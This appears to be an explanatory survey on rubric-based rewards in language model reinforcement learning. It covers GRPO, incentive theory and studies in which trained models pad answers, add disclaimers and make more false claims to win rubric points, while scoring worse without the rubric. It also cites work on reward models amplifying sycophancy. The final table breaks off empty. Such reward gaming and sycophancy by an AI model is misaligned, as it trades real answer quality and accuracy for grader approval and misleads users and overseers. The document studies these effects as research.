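# Selective Effort under Rubric-Based Rewards in Language Model Training

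## How rubric rewards work and what they leave unscored

In language model training, a rubric is a written list of criteria for checking an answer to a prompt. Developers often refine a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards more likely. A rubric reward is computed from a grader's verdicts on the criteria. The grader is usually a second language model, but it can also be a program or a person. No rubric lists everything that makes an answer good, so selective effort is possible, where training makes the model better at what the rubric scores and worse at what it leaves out.

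A medical example shows what such a list looks like. A man of 50 weighs 65 kg, and his blood has become dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The question comes from a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, released together with their rubrics. Slightly shortened, the rubric for this one is:

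| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose corrects the acidosis only in part | 4 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq, then the lower, safer dose | 3 |
| Works in the patient's weight and blood values | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis, needing caution | 2 |
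| Pitfall: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 |

### Why rubrics came into use

Reinforcement learning had its clearest early successes with language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run a set of tests. Most questions people ask a model can't be checked this way. The older substitute is a reward model: people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. Reward models are also opaque. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, put this first among the motives for rubrics, since a list of verdicts, unlike a single number, shows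 why an answer scored badly.

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement and sort them by how finely they divide a judgment, from one overall mark to "atomic" lists of yes-or-no questions. The bicarbonate rubric is an atomic list.

*Rubrics as Rewards* treats the ordinary right-or-wrong reward as a special case of a rubric reward, in which the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer", with a weight of one. Adding criteria extends the reward to questions where correctness has several parts, and allows partial credit for answers that meet only some of the criteria. To produce rubrics at scale, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, about seven or eight per prompt on average. The resulting rewards outperformed a grader's overall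 mark by up to 31% in relative terms on a medical benchmark.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. In the form used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training on clinical questions among other domains, it reads

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it does not. A penalty criterion has a negative weight, so it lowers the numerator when it applies and never enters the denominator. The clip turns any negative result into zero.

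Suppose one answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains why the first dose should stop short of full correction. It earns 9 of 22 possible points (5 + 4), a reward of 0.41. A second answer applies the formula, uses the patient's values, says that such severe acidosis calls for caution, and then recommends all 780 mEq with no warning. It also earns 9 points (5 + 3 + 2 − 1) and a reward of 0.41.

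For their runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with one weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. These weights separate the two answers, giving the first a score of 0.49 and the second 0.38.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) handles penalties differently. It gives credit for each penalty an answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. An empty answer to the bicarbonate question would then earn 1/23 instead of the 0 it gets under the first formula. For answers to the same prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant scale and a constant shift, both of which the training algorithm described below cancels. The exception is when the first formula clips a negative total to zero, because an answer with five dangerous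 statements then scores no worse than an answer with one.

All of these use additive aggregation, a weighted sum in which credit on one criterion can offset failure on another. Under holistic aggregation, the grader reads the whole list alongside the answer and returns a single rating, from 1 to 10 in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues tried both and got their strongest results overall from the holistic rating, though they acknowledge that the sum is easier to interpret. A grader giving a single rating can treat the wrong dose as enough to fail the answer or give it little weight, and a reader can't tell which from a rating of 7. The sum has remained the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

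### What GRPO does with the reward

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to turn rewards into changes in the model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues). GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

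If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.224, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the last two answers more likely and every token in the first two less likely, by an amount that depends on the answer's advantage.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Four answers scoring 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would get the same advantages as four whose scores were evenly spaced but much further apart, so if the answers tie on the hard criteria, a heading or a disclaimer can determine the whole update. If all four score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Partial credit is attractive partly because it can avoid this on a difficult question, where a right-or-wrong check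 may give all four answers zero but one would still score highest on a rubric.

GRPO calculates advantages only from rewards, so two answers with the same rubric reward get the same advantage. If two answers to the bicarbonate question both score 0.6, one might add that the doctors must find and treat the cause of the acidosis, while the other adds an invented drug interaction. No criterion covers either addition, so GRPO reinforces both equally.

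"Equally" needs a qualification when the answers differ in length. The original algorithm averages over the tokens of each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this reinforces each token more strongly in shorter answers with positive advantages and penalizes each token less in longer answers with negative advantages. The algorithm can therefore introduce a length bias that isn't in the rubric. The same paper proposes a variant that omits the divisions by length and by standard deviation.

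The KL penalty in the original objective protects unscored qualities by discouraging the policy from drifting from a reference copy of itself, though it preserves bad habits as well as good ones. *DeepSeekMath* included this penalty, but the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* do not.

### RubricHub and HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric training comes from two collections. One is *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has about 110,000 training prompts with machine-written rubrics, covering medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Several language models draft criteria from reference answers. Another step merges the drafts, and a final one compares two strong answers and adds stricter criteria that might tell them apart. Prompts in medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each. Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty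 and with only positive weights on the criteria. Adding negatively weighted criteria lowered their 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to graders' poor accuracy with such criteria.

In one sample prompt, a patient whose ankle cast has just come off asks why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Two of them, worth 19 points together, require a list of warning signs such as fever or severe pain. The final five, worth 42 points together, require exact terms, headings and formatting, including the phrase "dependent rubor", a disclaimer that opens with a set word, and a numbered list with bold headings. Their place at the end suggests that they come from the step that makes rubrics stricter.

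HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is used mainly for evaluation. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. The physicians came from 60 countries (*Medmarks*, 2026), and the median number of criteria per conversation is 11 (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the weighted share defined above. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of every conversation, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets single conversations go negative before averaging, so scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable.

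A subset called HealthBench Consensus applies 34 standard criteria to 3,671 conversations. Several physicians validated these criteria, which concern critical behaviours such as sending someone to emergency care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses them as held-out criteria, keeping them out of the training reward and using them only to test the result. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the newer HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for response length. The original benchmark counted length only where a criterion mentioned it.

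### Three ways for work to go unscored

In the simplest case, work goes unscored because no criterion mentions it. The bicarbonate rubric has no criterion about the cause of the acidosis, and none of the 30 ankle criteria rewards a short answer. Such gaps follow a pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, held 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, held 8.6%. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. They argue convincingly that a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

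Work can also go effectively unscored when other criteria outweigh the one that names it. An answer to the ankle patient that fails both warning-sign criteria loses about 8% of the available points, and the formatting items alone can more than make up for that. Someone who saw warning signs in the rubric would assume that training keeps them in the answers. Policies do exploit such trade-offs, at least in medicine, though how far they do so is an empirical question.

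Finally, a grader may misjudge work that a criterion names. Mahmoud and colleagues found graders that passed answers for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, or for claims the answers did not contain. Fan and colleagues calculate a criterion's real influence on the reward as its weight times the gap between the average score the grader gives to answers that meet it and to answers that do not. With yes-or-no verdicts, that gap is the rate of correct passes minus the rate of false ones. If a grader passes 95% of the answers that state the right dose and 65% of those that do not, a ten-point criterion has a real influence of only three points. For one small grader, Mistral-7B, the gap averaged 0.71 but varied widely between criteria.

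Grader errors and gaps in the rubric need different fixes. A more accurate grader still won't score a quality that the rubric omits, and adding a criterion helps little if the grader cannot judge it. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate these problems. In the first, stronger graders apply the same rubric to the same answers, which exposes mistaken verdicts. In the second, strong graders choose between answers without seeing any rubric, which can reveal what the rubric misses.

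### What can happen to an unscored quality

"Effort" refers to output and measurable work, such as whether the answer contains the warning, how many sources an agent opened, and whether it ran the tests. It does not imply that the model feels it is trying or slacking.

Training can have four outcomes for an unscored quality: omission, crowding out, no change and spillover. Suppose that before training the model usually told the doctors to look for the cause of the acidosis. In omission, the model stops giving this advice. In crowding out, it still gives the advice, but in the last line of a long answer full of material that earns points, where a hurried doctor will miss it. Shortening the answer might fix crowding out, but not omission. If there is no change, the advice appears as often and as clearly as before. In spillover, practice on a scored quality, such as justifying a cautious dose,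 also improves the unscored one, so the model discusses the cause more often and more clearly.

Omission and crowding out count as selective effort only if the scored qualities improved and the training caused the unscored ones to decline. A low mark for the trained policy doesn't establish this, because the base model (the same model before rubric training) may have done no better. A study therefore needs at least a comparison with the base model. A second policy trained on the same prompts with a different reward is a stronger control, because it shows whether the rubric reward caused the decline or whether any further training would have.

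## Why rewarding some qualities can lower or raise the others

Employers can measure some parts of a job but not others, and a bonus for the measurable parts may draw work away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the economic model of this problem that later writers on AI borrowed. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Either can happen in the model, depending on whether one kind of teaching makes the other easier or harder.

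### A worker with two tasks

Two tasks are enough to show the mechanism. A worker does an amount $t_1$ of scored work and an amount $t_2$ of unscored work. The employer pays $a$ per unit of scored work and nothing for the unscored kind, but the worker values unscored work for its own sake, at $b$ per unit. (A teacher may simply like discussing essays.) The effort costs the worker

$$C = \frac{t_1^2}{2} + \frac{t_2^2}{2} + g\,t_1 t_2$$

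The squared terms make each further unit of a task more tiring than the one before. The last term, with $g$ between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. The worker chooses the amounts that maximize $a t_1 + b t_2 - C$, and so adds work until the next unit of each task costs exactly what it brings in:

$$a = t_1 + g\,t_2, \qquad b = t_2 + g\,t_1$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$t_1 = \frac{b\,(-g) + a}{1-g^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{b - g\,a}{1-g^2}$$

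With $b = 1$, a pay rise from 1 to 1.5 has these effects:

| Interaction | Pay $a$ | Scored work $t_1$ | Unscored work $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.5$ | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $g = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| $g = -0.5$ | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $g = -0.5$ | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When $g$ is positive, economists call the tasks substitutes because doing more of one makes the other harder, as when an afternoon of test drill leaves a teacher too tired for essays. When $g$ is negative, the tasks are complements. For example, preparing a clear lesson on fractions might also make it easier to teach mathematical reasoning, in which case a bonus for teaching fractions would also increase the teaching of reasoning. If $g$ is zero, paying for one task doesn't affect the other.

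### When weaker pay is better

If the employer can measure scored work exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best pay rate reduces here to $a = B_1 - g B_2$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a unit of scored and unscored work. Suppose $B_1 = 1.5$ and $B_2 = 1$. With substitutes ($g = 0.5$), the best rate is 1.0, which is less than the scored work is worth. Paying 1.5 would reduce the joint surplus (the value of the work plus the worker's satisfaction, minus the cost of effort) from 1.67 to 1.50. With complements ($g = -0.5$), the best rate is 2.0, which is more than the scored work is worth by itself. Noisy measurement lowers the best rate in both cases, because pay then depends partly on luck and the employer has to compensate a worker who dislikes risk.

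When an employer can't measure an essential part of a job, it may be best to offer no bonus for the parts that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor renovating a house, where the owner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Punctuality and these unmeasured qualities draw on the same stock of attention, and the job is worth nothing to the owner without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention to it, so a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes the contractor will willingly do some work without a bonus. Another remedy is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

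### Contracts and rewards that leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to AI by treating a reward function as an incomplete contract. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every circumstance, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court can't verify some of the things they care about. Reward designers leave gaps for much the same reasons. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to score whether the car makes room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers may need to keep the reward for speed deliberately weak, and should sometimes leave out an outcome they could easily measure. By the same reasoning, an accurate rubric criterion can still do harm. They argue by analogy, without experiments.

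In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved a theorem about a world with several attributes that people value, where more of each is better and a shared limit on resources eventually forces trade-offs between them. The reward includes only some of the attributes. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because at any other point the system could still give up a little of an omitted attribute to get more of a rewarded one.

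Their illustration is a system that ranks posts for users. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only the first two. If the system raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, the incomplete reward at first increases the total, which peaks at 20 when every attribute is at 5. The total then falls to about 14.1, less than it was at the start, as the rewarded attributes reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero.

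A second theorem gives conditions for a worse outcome, in which true value eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to lower true value that much. The optimizer must also keep pushing toward the highest possible reward, and the reward must stay fixed.

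Rubric training only partly meets these conditions. Runs stop early, and some losses are limited because a response can do no more than omit a warning entirely, though the harm from that omission isn't limited in the same way. The base model may also be using its resources badly, so training can improve both scored and unscored qualities before any trade-off begins. The theorem therefore describes the end result of unlimited optimization and gives little guidance about the first few hundred steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value can rise if the system holds the omitted attributes fixed, or if people keep updating the reward as their most pressing concerns change.

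Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI agents. Their agent divides a limited amount of computation among many qualities, and its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the designer wants. They assume only that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing something, not that it does so consciously. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation get less than their ideal share of computation. The shortfall is smaller when work on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, but they argue that it persists as long as the two are imperfectly correlated.

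A quality can receive less effort than is ideal and still improve on the base model. Suppose two qualities matter equally and each grows with the square root of the tokens spent on it, but the evaluation gives one of them twice the weight. With 1,000 tokens, the ideal split is 500 each, and the trained agent splits them 800 to 200. If the base model wrote only 200 tokens, 100 on each quality, then the quality with less weight still improved. Wang and Huang call under-investment inevitable, and it is when measured against the ideal split, but selective effort requires a decline from the base model, which their proof does not establish.

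### What is scarce for a language model

A worker's tasks compete because effort is tiring. A language model doesn't get tired from writing a careful paragraph, so its tasks don't compete for that reason. Several other things are limited, though, and they don't all work the same way.

Answer length is the most obvious limit. Once an answer reaches a hard length cap, every sentence added for credit replaces another, much as in the substitutes case. Below the cap, the answer can grow, and the risk is instead crowding out. An agent's token budget works similarly, since a search that earns credit may use up the tokens needed to check a source.

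More computation may not restore the balance between qualities. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, model a language model's output as maximizing a reward within limits on computation and capability. A capability limit might, for example, prevent the model from reducing its hallucinations without getting worse at something else. Under these assumptions, more computation increases the amount of output but doesn't make any new mix of qualities possible.

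Training updates are also limited, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) notes that each one is typically small. Two scored criteria can compete for these updates. No update targets an unscored quality, so extra steps only expose it to more side effects.

A cap on drift limits training much as finite effort limits a worker. Drift here means KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), which studies rewards that a program can verify, proves that any cap on drift also caps the reward that training can reach. But while a teacher must keep putting effort into essays to go on teaching them, a model uses none of its permitted drift by leaving an unscored habit as it was. The cap is therefore not, by itself, a reason for unscored qualities to decline.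 Whether they do depends on which habits accompany the answers that score well.

### The covariance rule

An idealized form of training makes this exact. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and let $R(y)$ be the answer's reward. Now reweight the answers in proportion to $e^{kR}$:

$$\pi_k(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{kR(y)}}{Z(k)}, \qquad Z(k) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{kR(y)}$$

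At $k = 0$ this is the base model, and a larger $k$ favours high rewards more strongly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this policy uniquely maximises the average reward minus $1/k$ times the KL divergence from the base model. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports that the drift never shrinks as $k$ grows, so increasing $k$ can use up more of any drift allowance.

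Let $u(y)$ be an unscored quality of the answer. Its average under the new policy is

$$E_k[u] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,u(y)\,e^{kR(y)}}{Z(k)}$$

Differentiating $e^{kR}$ with respect to $k$ brings down a factor of $R$, and the quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dk}E_k[u] = E_k[uR] - E_k[u]\,E_k[R] = \text{Cov}_k(u, R)$$

The unscored quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Training lowers it if better-scoring answers tend to have less of it and raises it if they tend to have more. In this setting, training treats answers with the same reward the same way, so an unscored quality can change only through its association with the reward.

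Suppose four equally likely answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $u$ values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 0.5 and 0.65. Multiplying each reward's deviation from its average by the corresponding deviation for $u$ gives −0.075, −0.005, −0.005 and −0.075. The mean of these products is the covariance, −0.04, so moving from $k = 0$ to $k = 1$ should lower average $u$ by about 0.04. In the exact calculation, average $u$ falls from 0.65 to 0.61, while the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the order of the $u$ values is reversed, the same change in $k$ raises average $u$ to 0.69, which is spillover.

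For a quality that is either present or absent, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the average reward of answers with the quality minus the average reward of those without it, where $p$ is the share of answers that have it. Suppose 60% of the base model's answers to the bicarbonate question tell the doctors to look for the cause of the acidosis. If those answers average 0.45 and the others 0.50, perhaps because the advice replaces material that earns points, the covariance is 0.24 × −0.05, or −0.012. The rate would then fall to about 58.8% at $k = 1$. A habit present in nearly every answer has almost no covariance with anything, so its rate is unlikely to change much at first.

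When criterion scores are added without clipping, the reward's covariance with $u$ is the weighted sum of each criterion's covariance with $u$. An auditor could therefore look for the criteria that pull a valued quality down. The covariances have to be computed across answers to the same prompt. Easy prompts may produce answers that are good in every respect, and pooling them with hard ones can make $u$ and $R$ look positively correlated when they are negatively correlated within each prompt.

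Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this rule for a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and they tested whether it correctly predicts the direction of change. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. These results support the mechanism, but the test only used reward models to select among finished answers, so it doesn't show how well the rule predicts the outcome of a full rubric training run.

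### Why the direction can change during training

The covariance in the formula is calculated over the current policy's answers. It is the base model's covariance only at the start, because training changes the mix of answers.

Keep the four rewards above but let $u$ be 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The worst-scoring answer is also poor on the unscored quality, the middle two are good, and the best-scoring one gained its last points by sacrificing $u$. The initial covariance between reward and $u$ is positive, at 0.0125. Average $u$ rises from 0.525 to 0.535 at $k = 2$ as bad answers become rarer, so a check this early in a run would show a small spillover. After that, probability shifts mainly from the second-best answer to the best-scoring one, which has a lower $u$. By $k = 10$ the average has dropped to 0.45.

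*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to state that a proxy score can rise while true value falls when the covariance with the proxy is positive and the covariance with true value is not. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe how true value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. They derive at most one turning point, but the covariance formula allows more if a quality rises and falls repeatedly as reward increases.

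Rare answers can also reverse the direction of the effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that because the weights are exponential, a handful of answers with very high rewards can come to dominate the average even if they barely affected it at first. A sample of a few dozen answers from the base model may contain none of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic, in which the policy with a high proxy reward made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, something human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy had tracked the true goal well in ordinary driving but failed outside it.

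Training also differs from reweighting because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update on one medical question can therefore change answers to another, including qualities that had no covariance with the reward on either question. Measuring the covariance on the base model takes little compute and gives a forecast for early training, but an auditor would need to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

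### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Some of the economic advice is no longer justified when the worker is a model. In the two-task example, paying 1.5 instead of 1.0 raised the value of the output to the employer from 1.67 to 2.33. The lower rate was better only because the comparison included the worker's effort and lost satisfaction, and a developer has nothing comparable to include for a language model. The house contractor argument applies better to models, because it depends on unmeasured work being essential to the job.

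Halving every point in a rubric does not weaken the incentives, because GRPO cancels any constant scale. A developer who wants weaker incentives has to take fewer or smaller training steps, strengthen the penalty for drift from the reference model, or reduce one criterion's weight relative to the others.

Another difference is how much the worker understands about what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone hired to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that does not mention a vase in the way. The person walks around it, knowing that law, custom and reputation fill gaps in contracts. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. A language model falls between the two, since it has learned many of these unstated expectations from human writing and often adds a warning nobody requested.

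Those habits are the nearest thing a language model has to $b$, the worker's own motive for unscored work. In the economic model, $b$ stays fixed while pay changes, so a teacher whose bonus ends can go back to essays the next term. But training changes a language model's habits, and the changes remain after the rewards stop.

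## What happens to qualities the rubric never mentions

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics. Graders preferred its answers to the base model's when they saw a rubric of the same kind, but preferred the base model's when they judged the same answers without one. Other studies found that rubric training improved qualities the rubric didn't score, but most of these trained under tighter limits or measured something other than a reader's overall preference.

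### The same answers judged with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on RubricHub prompts. They did two runs on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak grader and the other used a strong one. The strong grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of verdicts. The panel also compared the final model from the medical run with the strong grader against the base model on 500 prompts.

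The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, while the opposite happened on only eight.

In the rubric-free comparison, the graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column shows how the ratings changed when the same two models answered HealthBench questions, which were not used in training.

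| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Each panel member found a gain in completeness and losses in correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where the base model won 57% of the rubric-free comparisons, excluding ties.

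Quality declined in all four runs. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Grader errors therefore account for part of the decline, but quality still fell when the grader applied the rubric well. Even in science with the strong grader, where the decline was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

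Even the "rubric-free" prompt guided the graders by naming the five qualities and telling them to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This preference is sensible in medicine, but it favours the base model's style, and a reader who wants every possibility listed might choose differently. No people compared the answers. Human experts did judge other answers on single criteria, and the panel's verdicts matched theirs fairly well, which supports the panel's use of rubrics more than its overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

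### Why the rubric favours longer answers

The proposed cause is that presence criteria hold about 90% of the rubrics' weight. A policy can therefore gain far more by adding material than by removing errors or padding. During the medical run, the weighted share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the graders' safety rating fell slightly, so the added warnings apparently did little for safety as the graders understood it. Answers met slightly fewer absence criteria overall. The share met fell from 59.4% to 53.0% for criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, but rose from 36.2% to 39.1% for those that require statements to be correct.

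The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points during training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). The number of absence criteria met had about zero correlation with length or the number of claims.

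Comparing each prompt only with itself removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of time. Any two quantities that grow during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither causes the other. The correlations are therefore consistent with presence criteria causing the longer answers, but don't establish it.

### Omission or crowding out

The ratings point mostly to crowding out. Completeness rose, so the trained model probably still covered most of what the base model had covered, but readers had to find it in an answer nearly three times as long. The average answer was very roughly 1,400 tokens, below the cap of 2,000, so the model could usually add material without removing any.

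The loss of factual correctness is harder to classify, because the graders' scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors scores 5, and one with three or four errors scores 3. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error and scores about 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three and scores 3. In the medical run, presence credit had almost no correlation with the error rate (−0.01), so much of the lower rating may come from making more claims at the same level of accuracy. A patient still reads more false statements in the longer answer, and shortening it would help only if the cuts removed the errors.

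Average ratings can miss important omissions. If a policy drops the one warning that matters but adds ten minor facts, its completeness rating might still rise. Detecting such an omission requires criteria for specific behaviours, like the held-out physician criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Changing the reward to test the cause

A stronger test of the explanation is to change the reward and leave the rest of the training alone. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did this with the same base model, the same RubricHub medical prompts and the same rubric-free grading prompt. They call the usual rubric reward coverage, $C$. To this they add precision, $P$, the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the criteria, and sentences that address the same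 criterion split the credit for it. The new reward is a weighted harmonic mean:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. With $\beta = 1$, a ten-sentence answer that covers 50% of the rubric and has six correct and necessary sentences gets a combined reward of 0.55. If the policy expands the answer to thirty sentences, nine of them correct and necessary, and coverage rises to 60%, the combined reward falls to 0.40.

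When coverage was the only reward, the trained policy's win rate against its base model was 10.6% on the medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. With precision in the reward, the win rates were 68.0% and 74.1%. These answers were shorter by a factor of 2.6 and covered about as much of the rubric.

Both policies trained on the same prompts, so further training alone can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the decline came from what the reward left out, and that rubric training doesn't have to produce it. But the combined reward scores correctness and brevity, so the recovery isn't spillover. Ryu and colleagues also report that coverage levels off early under the ordinary reward while the win rate keeps falling, so the later part of such a run adds little coverage as the losses grow.

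### Where rubric training improved what it did not score

Gunjal and colleagues tested their science policy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the results of ten evaluations. The policy outscored its base model, and it also beat a policy trained on a grader's overall score without a rubric, by up to 7% in relative terms. The training prompts matched the benchmark's subject areas, but headings and disclaimers earn no credit on a multiple-choice test. Training the policy to write answers that meet detailed criteria therefore seems to have also made it better at choosing correct ones.

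The HealthBench gain of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy is weaker evidence. Training raised the policy's score from 0.212 to 0.308, but graders without a rubric rated its answers to the same questions slightly lower overall than the base model's. Like the training rubrics, HealthBench mostly rewards answers for including particular content, so it gives credit for much the same additions.

That imbalance may also help explain why pitfall criteria made no difference in one experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Policies trained with and without them both scored 37.2% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model writing a rubric is poor at predicting the policy's errors. Or the criteria may have reduced errors, but the benchmark gave errors too little weight for the reduction to affect the score.

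The widest transfer appears in the work of Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The grader saw the source passage, but the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. On held-out questions its rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The researchers then tested it on four benchmarks unrelated to the documents:

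| Benchmark | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
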